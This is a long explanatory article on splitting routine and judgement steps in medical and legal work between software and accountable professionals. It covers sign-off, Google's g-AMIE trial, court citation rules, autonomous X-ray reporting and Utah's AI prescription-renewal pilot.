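# Automating routine steps in clinical and legal work while people remain responsible

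## Dividing a professional's work between software and a person

Software now does parts of doctors' and lawyers' work that a trained person used to do, such as retrieving records, marking suspicious areas on a scan, finding past court decisions and drafting text. A person remains responsible for the result. For example, a doctor signs the report, and a lawyer signs the document that goes to the court. "Ambidextrous" design is one name for arranging a single workflow (the steps from request to finished result) so that software does the routine parts by itself and helps a person with the rest.

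Automation means that software performs a step, or a whole case, without a person doing it too. Augmentation means that a person performs the step with help from software. Which one suits a step depends largely on whether the step is routine or requires judgement. A routine step has a checkable right answer, settled rules and few exceptions. In a judgement step, the rules don't settle the answer, and someone must weigh context, values or conflicting evidence.

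Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, and liability is the legal obligation to pay or face a penalty for harm. They can fall on different parties, as when a hospital pays compensation for a missed tumour but the doctor who signed the report has to explain how she missed it. Her signature is a sign-off, a named professional's approval of an output before it takes effect. A handover transfers unfinished work, with its information and responsibility, from one party to another. For example, software may stop partway through a case and pass it to a doctor, or a lawyer may leave a half-written draft to a colleague.

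### A chest X-ray report and a court filing

A family doctor suspects pneumonia and asks a hospital for a chest X-ray. A radiographer, who operates the machine, takes the image. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, writes a report on it. In simplified form the work runs like this:

| Step | Kind | Who could do it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the image and check its quality | Routine | Radiographer, with software checks | Radiographer |
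| Fetch the patient's earlier scans | Routine | Software | Hospital |
| Look for abnormalities | Routine on a clear image, judgement on a doubtful one | Software, radiologist or both | Radiologist |
| Decide what the findings mean for this patient | Judgement | Radiologist, with software help | Radiologist |
| Put the findings into standard wording | Routine | Software | Radiologist |
| Sign the report | Judgement | Radiologist | Radiologist |
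| Send it to the family doctor | Routine | Software | Hospital |

The court filing is a written request that a judge dismiss a claim against a client.

| Step | Kind | Who could do it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the documents in the case | Routine | Software or a junior lawyer | Signing lawyer |
| Search for relevant statutes and past decisions | Routine for a settled point, judgement for a new one | Software, lawyer or both | Signing lawyer |
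| Choose which arguments to make | Judgement | Lawyer, with software help | Signing lawyer |
| Draft the text | Judgement | Lawyer, with software help | Signing lawyer |
| Check that every cited decision exists and supports the point | Routine for existence, judgement for support | Software for existence, lawyer for support | Signing lawyer |
| Work out the deadline and apply the court's format | Routine | Software | Signing lawyer |
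| Sign | Judgement | Lawyer | Signing lawyer |
| Submit | Routine | Software | Signing lawyer |

The third column leaves a lot of room for software, but the last column hardly changes, and in the filing it does not change at all. Most disputes about this kind of work come from that mismatch.

A routine step can also be dangerous. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk and complexity separately. It classes dispensing medicines as low in complexity but high in risk, and recommends strict human oversight for such tasks even if a machine does part of the job. Working out a filing deadline is a legal equivalent, because the rule is settled but a wrong date can lose the case.

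Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose three tests for how much of a task to delegate: whether a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what follows if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest. A non-existent citation is easy to spot and correct, since anyone can look it up before the filing goes in. A chest X-ray wrongly reported as normal is hard to correct in time, because once the report has gone out nobody has much reason to look at the image again. The tests came out of workshop discussions among researchers, companies and regulators, and the paper applies them to social surveys, so they are a sensible checklist that still needs to be tried in a clinic or a law firm.

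### Where automation can enter

The question of whether a hospital "automates X-ray reports" is too coarse, because a system can automate some stages of the work more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work that a machine might take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages.

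For the X-ray, software at the gathering stage pulls up the patient's earlier scans. At the analysis stage it outlines a shadow on the lung and estimates how likely the shadow is to be a tumour. At the decision stage it would class the image as normal, and at the action stage it would send that result to the family doctor. In the legal case, the steps are retrieving past decisions, summarising how each bears on the claim, choosing which argument to make, and filing the document with the court.

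Sign-off normally comes between deciding and acting, so two hospitals could truthfully tell patients that a doctor signs every report while automating very different amounts of the work. One might automate the first three stages almost completely and have a radiologist approve conclusions she had no part in reaching. The other might automate only the gathering of earlier scans and leave the radiologist to read each image from scratch.

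Parasuraman and his co-authors also rank the criteria for choosing a level of automation. The effect on human performance comes first, and the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions are secondary. They put human performance first because automation changes what the person does and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. For example, a radiologist whose software drafts the report must now check the draft, and skill at reading images does not guarantee skill at checking.

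### Where "ambidextrous" comes from

The word "ambidexterity" comes from management research, where it originally described whole organisations. O'Reilly and Tushman, in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, define it as the ability to both exploit and explore, which means competing in mature markets, which reward efficiency and control, and in new ones, which demand flexibility and experiment. A newspaper that keeps its profitable print edition running while it builds a digital one is doing both. This is difficult because the two activities draw on the same money and staff. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) traces that point to a 1991 paper by James March, who wrote that they "compete for scarce resources".

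*Organizational Ambidexterity* (Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways for a firm to combine exploration with routine work. It can put exploration in a separate unit, as Nestlé did with the coffee maker Nespresso, which stayed fully autonomous inside the group for more than two decades. Or it can have the same people do both, as when production workers follow a bureaucratic structure for routine tasks and move into looser groups, such as quality circles, for other tasks. Critics say that separate units create little value until someone recombines their work, and that people who do both jobs bring the same experience and habits to each, which limits how far they can explore. Hospitals and law firms face a similar choice when they decide whether software and professionals should take different cases or work on the same ones.

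The analogy is limited because exploiting and exploring are not the same as routine and judgement. A radiologist puzzling over a faint shadow is exercising judgement, but she is not exploring in the management sense, because she is using knowledge her profession already has.

No established design standard is called "ambidextrous", but related guidance exists under other names. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Afroogh and his co-authors assign AI an autonomous, assistive or adversarial role; in the adversarial role, it argues against the human's decision. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes a "delegation" pattern, in which an expert hands well-understood tasks to AI and reviews at least a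 sample of the results. Of these, only the FAA document is an official standard, and it was written for aviation systems.

### Why the boundary moves

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, give the fullest argument for treating automation and augmentation together. They start from three business books that advised companies to augment their staff and be wary of automating. That advice assumes a manager can choose one or the other. Raisch and Krakowski accept that a manager can do so for a single task at a single moment, but argue that this is not possible over a longer period or across neighbouring tasks.

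Their example of change over time is recruitment at JP Morgan Chase. Experienced staff worked with an AI system for a year to find what predicted good job performance and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. This augmentation produced rules, which the bank then used to automate the assessment of candidates. But the system learned from past employees. If future bankers need data-science skills that few past employees had, its rules will no longer predict performance well, and people will have to return to the task. X-ray software would have the same problem if a new lung disease appeared after its training.

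Automating one step can change the tasks around it. At the fragrance company Symrise, perfumers spent two years refining a model built on a database of 1.7 million fragrances, after which the company let software generate new formulas alone. The perfumers now enter the customer's requirements, often going back to adjust them, then choose one of the proposed formulas and refine it with the software, sometimes through hundreds of rounds. Automating legal search would probably change a lawyer's day in a similar way, with less time spent looking for decisions and more spent framing the query and judging the results.

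Raisch and Krakowski also claim that relying too much on either automation or augmentation is self-reinforcing. A firm that automates to cut costs pushes its competitors to do the same. Its experts leave or lose their skills, which makes the automated process harder to change, so the firm keeps automating. A firm that only augments pays for long rounds of joint work between people and machines. Many of these efforts fail and human biases persist, but managers who have already spent heavily are tempted to spend more to justify the investment.

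The first of these cycles is more convincing because loss of skill is a concrete reason why turning back gets harder, and one that doctors and lawyers can recognise. The second depends on managers continuing to spend money on something that is failing, which could happen with any expensive project. Raisch and Krakowski build both cycles from earlier research and do not measure either, and their detailed company cases concern firms that combined the two approaches. Unilever, for instance, automated its first assessment of job candidates and kept people in the final selection. It reported saving 70,000 person-days of interviewing and assessment, cutting the time to hire from four months to two weeks, and increasing the ethnic and gender diversity of new hires by 16%, but none of these figures shows whether the new hires were better at their jobs.

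General-purpose language models now search, summarise and draft within a single system, which widens the range of steps an organisation might automate. This dates Raisch and Krakowski's 2021 claim that a machine is limited to the specific task it was trained for, but their argument about responsibility does not depend on that claim. They hold that people can take responsibility only if they keep some involvement in the task and some control over it. They recommend that people retain responsibility for the whole process, citing studies in which this made people more vigilant. People disagree sharply about whether signing at the end is enough involvement.

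The case of UBS's investment bank comes closest to joining the two meanings of "ambidextrous". The bank automated how it read and carried out clients' fund transfer requests, which had each taken a banker 45 minutes, and gave its bankers an AI tool for developing trading strategies in the time saved. Raisch and Krakowski describe this as exploiting cost efficiencies while exploring new services for clients.

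### Whether the combination performs better

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Afroogh and his co-authors, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g of −0.23, where zero would mean no difference). Decision tasks showed a loss, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. These results are less favorable than Weiss's starting premise, that a professional with good software will outperform either one alone. Weiss gives a doctor with an AI model as the standard example.

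Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. Combining people and AI improved performance where people were better on their own (0.46), but adding a person reduced it where the AI was better (−0.54). If that pattern holds as systems improve, adding a person will reduce performance on more tasks, and the case for keeping a person on every step will have to rest on something other than average performance. Two possible reasons are that a person may catch a rare and disastrous error that hardly affects the average, and that someone has to answer for the result.

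Leaving AI out can also be the right choice. Afroogh and his co-authors report a 2023 analysis by Dai and Singh of where to use AI in a patient's care. Dai and Singh favoured using it as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion, after the specialist, for high-risk patients. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, they favoured not using AI at all. This finding fits poorly with the framework that cites it, which leaves no kind of task to people alone.

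### Four views and five questions

Four views compete over how to divide the work:

- A professional should review and sign every output before it takes effect.
- Software should finish some cases alone while people take the others (role separation).
- Tools should leave experts enough of the real work to keep their skills.
- Human sign-off often gives a person the blame for an outcome without giving that person control over it.

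The choice between them turns on five questions:

1. Can anyone tell in advance which cases are routine?
2. Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes, or does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, defeat the check?
3. What fails in a takeover, when a person must resume control within seconds or minutes, as pilots and drivers sometimes must?
4. What gets lost when unfinished work passes from one party to another?
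5. Who bears the liability when software and several people each did part of the work?

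## The view that a professional should review and sign everything

On this view, software may prepare any part of the work as long as a professional reviews and signs the result. In some medical settings, a senior doctor must already co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. Supporters of this view would apply the same rule to software.

Their best argument concerns accountability when something goes wrong. A patient who received the wrong treatment needs someone to explain why, and it helps if everybody knew in advance who that would be, but software can't take that role. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority to solicitors in England and Wales, points out that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors answer for their work however they prepared it. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*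 (2026), an interim report from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, raises a related worry that if lawyers always had to name the AI tool they used, readers might conclude that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.

Professionals can also be punished for the work they sign. An English court can admonish a lawyer who puts false material before it, order her to pay the costs she wasted, refer her to her regulator, start contempt proceedings or send the matter to the police. A doctor can lose her licence. A hospital or court that relies on sign-off can use these existing penalties, whereas any other form of accountability for AI would need new rules and someone to enforce them.

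The professional may also know things that are not in the file. A family doctor may remember that a patient plays down his pain, and a lawyer may know that her client would rather settle than win. How much this adds depends on the workflow, since a reviewer who has never met the patient has only the same record as the software.

### How g-AMIE divides a consultation

Google researchers have built and tested a medical system that works this way. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but only a doctor can release them.

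The interview has three phases. First, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, its history, past illnesses, medicines and family background. Once it has enough information for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), it asks questions to tell those conditions apart. Finally, it gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

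Throughout the interview, a second component checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites it up to three times if it contains individual medical advice. Such advice is either a diagnosis of the particular patient or a recommendation of tests, drugs, lifestyle changes or other care tailored to that patient. When one actor playing a patient asked whether the problem might be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

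The difference between asking and advising is not always clear, however. Three medical students judged whether each of 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations contained medical advice, and they agreed 80% of the time. In the trial, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably advice.

After the interview, a third component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts:

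- Subjective: what the patient reports.
- Objective: measurements and test results.
- Assessment: the likely diagnosis and the alternatives.
- Plan: tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

It also drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and next steps to the patient in plain language.

The doctor sees all this in a "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message before she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguish four stages of a task that can be automated. g-AMIE gathers information, analyses it and proposes a decision, while the doctor keeps control of the action.

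The doctor can review and sign whenever she has time, because the patient has already left the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight and contrast it with Mo, a chat service on the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. A service like Mo can handle only as many patients as the doctors on duty can follow.

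### What the trial found

A laboratory that prepares clinical examinations wrote 60 cases with known answers, based on conditions the researchers chose. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to diagnose or manage independently, and half did not. Actors played each case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups, of 20 clinicians each, were also barred from giving advice and wrote the same kind of note and message as g-AMIE.

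Twenty primary care doctors with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing which came from software. Another 19 doctors graded the interviews, the original drafts and the edited versions. A language model checked the diagnoses against the known answers.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
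|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automatic rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Plan needed a clinically significant edit, in the reviewing doctor's view | 50% | 60% | 58.3% |
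| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The difference in performance between the software and the clinicians is the least reliable finding here. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job without specific training. Doctors in particular learn to form a diagnosis while taking a history, but here they had to withhold it from the patient. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how these professions perform in practice.

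The reviewing doctors' behaviour matters more for the argument about sign-off. They accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages but saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half the cases, so they were doing more than clicking "approve". They often added a step such as sending the patient to more urgent care. They also shortened notes that were much longer than the clinicians' own and corrected false details. In one case, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Such errors were about as common in the clinicians' notes.

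However, the independent graders judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. This may be partly because g-AMIE's drafts started at a higher standard, which left more room for edits to make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues add that many edits concerned safety warnings and small factual errors, which the grading captured poorly, and that nobody had trained the reviewers for the task. Still, on this evidence, the doctor's approval made someone accountable for the diagnosis but did not make it more accurate.

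The trial also differed greatly from real clinical practice. Actors with scripts played the patients, and the interviews took place by text chat, which ruled out physical examinations. The researchers told the reviewing doctors to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, but no patient could be harmed and no doctor risked losing a licence. A single grader judged whether each interview had kept to the ban on advice. All but one of the authors work for Google's research groups, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

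Some of the limits could have made sign-off look worse than it is. The cockpit only let doctors send the message or request a follow-up. In interviews afterwards, they asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, scheduling tests or calling an ambulance. They also wanted the screen to show whether the patient was in an emergency department or a primary care clinic. Without that information, a reviewer cannot contribute much of the context that is supposed to justify her role.

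### What a lawyer must check before filing

The closest legal counterpart is Garfield Law, an English firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, which set out a claimant's case. The Civil Justice Council reports that a human lawyer oversees all the firm's documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority required the firm to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. Most lawyers use AI less systematically, and professional bodies have explained to them what signing a document responsibly involves.

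In the United States, the main statement is Formal Opinion 512 from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* dates it to 29 July 2024. The opinion applies existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. Mitchell Williams' *ABA Addresses Lawyer Generative AI Use* reports that lawyers must verify what the software produces, may not rely on it alone for tasks that call for professional judgement, and must supervise other staff who use it. Katten Muchin Rosenman's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* adds that they must understand what their tools can and cannot do. The opinion is advisory, because state authorities license and discipline American lawyers. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* reports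 that the ABA committee expected the guidance to need updating as the technology developed.

English guidance changed several times in 2026, and the SRA notice published on 17 August is the most specific about checking. Before filing, a solicitor should be sure that every case she names is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances her argument. Software can help to confirm that a case exists, but the solicitor still has to judge whether it advances the argument.

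Lawyers do not generally have to tell the court that they used AI. But under October 2025 guidance from the judiciary of England and Wales, a judge may ask them to confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* reports that a tax tribunal went further in a 2026 case, *Elden*, after an appellant's written argument contained inaccurate case summaries. For the next hearing, the tribunal required the full judgment of every case cited, direct quotations from those judgments, and a signed confirmation that each statement of fact, case summary and reference had been checked.

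The duty to check extends to other people's work. A solicitor who supervises a junior remains accountable for what the junior produces, and may herself have broken the rules if false citations reach the court without adequate review. Firms need effective systems for supervising clients' cases, and at least one supervisor must have practised as a lawyer for three years or more.

English law also lets people without a licence carry out litigation tasks under the direction, management, supervision and control of an authorised person. The Court of Appeal held this in *Mazur* (2026), as RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports. The ruling is about human staff, so it does not settle how closely a lawyer must supervise software. The New Law Journal reports that the SRA expanded its guidance on supervision in June 2026 and that the new text addresses AI.

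Lawyers risk discipline for false citations. In *Ayinde* (2025), a High Court case, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application for wasted costs and referral to their regulators over such citations. The court said referral was likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before it. The SRA warns that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence, and it received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

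The Civil Justice Council considered whether lawyers should also declare their use of AI on each document. Its interim report proposed that the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility was enough for written arguments and statements of case. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it would soon be hard to say when someone had used it, and a declaration might raise more questions for the court and add delay. Some courts elsewhere disagree, including the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, which requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page.

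The council kept to its position in the final report, which Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates to 29 October 2026. It recommended no AI declaration for these documents, but it wants the court rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). It also recommended a practice direction that would gather the courts' expectations and penalties in one place. The committee responsible for the rules would still have to adopt these proposals.

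### Problems that a signature does not solve

In the same report, the council recommends different rules for evidence. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of the statement. Expert witnesses could use AI in that way, but would have to disclose it and give enough information for others to scrutinise the method.

A lawyer can sign an argument that software drafted and adopt it as her own once she has read it and decided it is sound, but she cannot do the same with a witness's memory. The Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes on a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to stress or make a causal link sound firmer than it did in the notes. Checking the finished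 text for obvious errors would not show whether this had happened.

A SOAP note raises a similar difficulty because it summarizes someone else's account. The g-AMIE cockpit addresses this by keeping the full transcript next to the note, so the doctor can compare the summary with the patient's own words. This helps only if she reads the transcript, which takes time.

Some harm also occurs before review. A solicitor who pastes a client's letters into a public chatbot has probably breached confidentiality, and the client may permanently lose the right to keep those letters out of court. Reviewing the chatbot's answer can't undo this. Supporters of sign-off therefore also need rules about what professionals may enter into the software.

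### The time that review takes

Checking uses up time that automation was meant to save. A doctor who wants to be sure of a diagnosis must review the evidence for it, which is a large part of making the diagnosis.

In the g-AMIE trial, review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. This figure is rough, because Vedadi and colleagues took the consultation times from an earlier AMIE study rather than including a group of unsupervised doctors in this one. The figure also leaves out follow-ups. The reviewing doctors declined to send g-AMIE's message in 4 of the 60 cases, and if each of those patients needed an ordinary consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

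Seven of the reviewing doctors gave interviews afterwards and described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were rewriting the same note for the patient, other clinicians and billing. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because they were longer, so shorter notes might save some of that time.

The main reply to the objection about cost is to separate the interview from the review. A doctor who had to watch the conversation live would save little time, since she would be occupied for as long as the patient was typing. If she reviews the transcript later, she can work through several cases in one sitting, and patients can describe their symptoms at any hour. But she can't ask a question when something in the transcript looks odd. She has to decide without the answer or start a second conversation, so the arrangement suits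 complaints that a patient can describe fully in one go.

The reply is weaker in law because lawyers already review drafts that someone else has written. How much time they save depends on how long the checks take. If a brief cites 20 decisions and a lawyer needs ten minutes to confirm that each one exists and supports the point, checking takes more than three hours, however quickly the software produced the draft. Under Opinion 512, her fee must be reasonable for the time spent and the value provided, so a client who pays by the hour gains only if the software saves more drafting time than it adds in checking.

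English lawyers no longer read everything during disclosure, the stage of litigation at which each side hands over relevant documents. The courts have accepted software that helps to sort these documents since a 2016 decision, *Pyrrho Investments*. The Civil Justice Council notes that, with newer AI tools, people need to take part in testing and validating the search but not in the final sorting. It knew of no dispute over this that had needed a court to step in, and its final report recommended no change, subject to a separate review of disclosure.

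## The view that software should handle some cases alone

Software that sorts documents for disclosure already works without a lawyer checking every result. Supporters of role separation want to extend this to some decisions about patients and clients. They accept that a professional should handle doubtful cases, but see little value in repeating work that software does reliably. They also expect this to save more time than having a professional review every case, because reviewing g-AMIE's work still took up much of a doctor's time.

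### Distrust and dependence in radiology

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America summarises their case in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. When a radiologist disagrees with the software assisting her, she has to decide whether to trust it or herself, often with no good way to tell which is right. Some radiologists disregard sound suggestions and others rely on bad ones. Rajpurkar describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He adds that American radiologists use AI surprisingly little after years of publicity. The editorial attributes this partly to unclear workflows, fear of liability and payment systems that don't support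 the technology.

Topol points out that several recent studies of generative AI failed to find the expected benefit from pairing it with doctors. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues partly supports him, since adding a person made results worse where the AI alone outperformed the person alone. But these findings don't show that doctors and AI would do better working separately. Showing that would require comparing the two arrangements in real hospitals, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

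They propose three models:

- **AI first:** The software does the opening part of the work, such as extracting the relevant background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. A trauma centre might use this model for chest X-rays overnight.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist reads the scan, and the software then writes up the report and recommends follow-up. The same trauma centre might switch to this model when it is teaching trainees.
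- **Allocation by case:** Software handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is. A screening system might clear normal results and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

Of the three models, only allocating whole cases lets software finish anything alone. The other two divide a single case into steps, so the radiologist still has to judge how much to trust the software's output. If the software leaves an old cancer out of the background summary, she may read the scan with the wrong expectations.

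When cases are divided between software and radiologists, whoever sets the sorting rule decides when to trust the software, instead of the radiologist. A hospital can test such a rule on thousands of past scans, which is a better basis for trust than one radiologist's impression of one image. However, the arrangement is safe only if the rule sorts cases correctly. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious version in breast screening, in which software decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan.

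Rajpurkar and Topol want a certification system to approve AI for particular clinical workflows. They think no single agency could run it. They would leave safety to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, and suggest that independent bodies judge how a system performs in practice.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some software can report a normal chest X-ray without a radiologist. The company Oxipit received the first European certificate for this use, a CE mark in class IIb, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). A CE mark shows that a product meets European Union requirements, and class IIb is the second-highest of the four main risk classes for medical devices.

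Nash and her co-authors, most of them from British hospitals and universities, consider whether the UK could do the same. They put the country's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Radiologists who spend time reading normal images have less time to find cancer in other patients.

Under the proposed pathway, software would report the X-rays it classed as normal and radiologists would report the rest. The doctor who requested an X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at one the software had cleared. Each automated report would carry a label, and patients could opt out. Radiologists would also read a random sample of the cleared images to estimate the error rate of the rest, a practice called audit sampling. This would replace hospitals' current audits of radiologists' reports, which are impossible when no radiologist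 has written a report.

UK law does not allow this yet. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, every imaging study needs an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and Nash and colleagues explain that a human operator must give the final signature on the report. A British hospital that bought Oxipit's software would still need a person to sign each normal result. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients to agree on the safety thresholds that would justify changing the rule.

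The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation, which includes judging what the findings mean for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that reports alone could read the X-ray correctly but skip the decision about what to do next, leaving the patient without a test she needs.

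Radiologists also don't agree on what "normal" means. A healthy 25-year-old and an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease have different normal X-rays, and after surgery some changes are expected while others need urgent treatment. One research group counted an image as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, not even long-standing changes or anatomical variations, and put images with minor findings in a separate "unremarkable" category. A hospital that also let software clear the unremarkable images would save more work but rely on it for more decisions about which findings matter. Nash and colleagues want a professional consensus or regulatory guidance to settle the definition before hospitals use the software, and want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used to train it.

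Partly because of these differences, estimates of how much work software could take over vary widely. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the share of X-rays software sorted alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Even 15.0% may be too high for the low end, because the review lists 28% for a Danish hospital study, but its own counts for that study imply that the software cleared only 130 of 1,529 images, or less than 9%. The 99.8% figure is not a realistic target, because it comes from a study in India in which the software missed a third of the abnormal images.

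Hospitals can set the software to be more cautious, but it then clears fewer normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which it caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, which would leave radiologists to read the other 33% to 72%. Radiologists would also have fewer easy cases between the difficult ones, so clearing half the images would probably save less than half their time.

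Vasilev and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The only large study they found under real-world conditions covered 575,549 X-rays, and software cleared 54.8% of them. But Vasilev also led that study, and no independent group has yet confirmed that other health systems could expect similar results.

Lack of public support is another obstacle. Nash and colleagues report a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous use. They attribute the survey to the Royal College of Radiologists but cite a 2023 article in an American journal, so the figures may not describe British opinion. The gap still suggests that most people who support AI as a tool do not endorse letting it work alone.

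### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

The US state of Utah has suspended some of the rules that would stop software from making medical decisions. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific requirements for a company during a limited trial. On 6 January 2026, the state announced an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic, which Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes as the first in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow this, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

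The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had in fact signed by 24 October 2025. Doctronic's software may renew a prescription that a licensed professional has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment or change a dose. A renewal has four steps:

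1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks why she takes the medicine, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines that might interact with it. It also asks whether she has had the right laboratory tests.
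4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of finishing it. The software must defer when a case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine. It must also defer if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

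The agreement lists about 190 eligible drugs. Many are common long-term treatments, such as atorvastatin for cholesterol, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and several contraceptives. The list excludes controlled substances, which carry a risk of misuse, and injections. But it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

Doctors check the software less closely as the pilot progresses:

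| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus deferred cases every quarter |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico story, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine during the first phase. The signed agreement instead sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. Since the drug list has nine classes, the press version would require doctors to review 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, doctors might see many of the drugs only once or twice before the second phase, and some not at all. However, the state can extend the first phase, since it requires evidence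 of consistent safety before the second phase begins.

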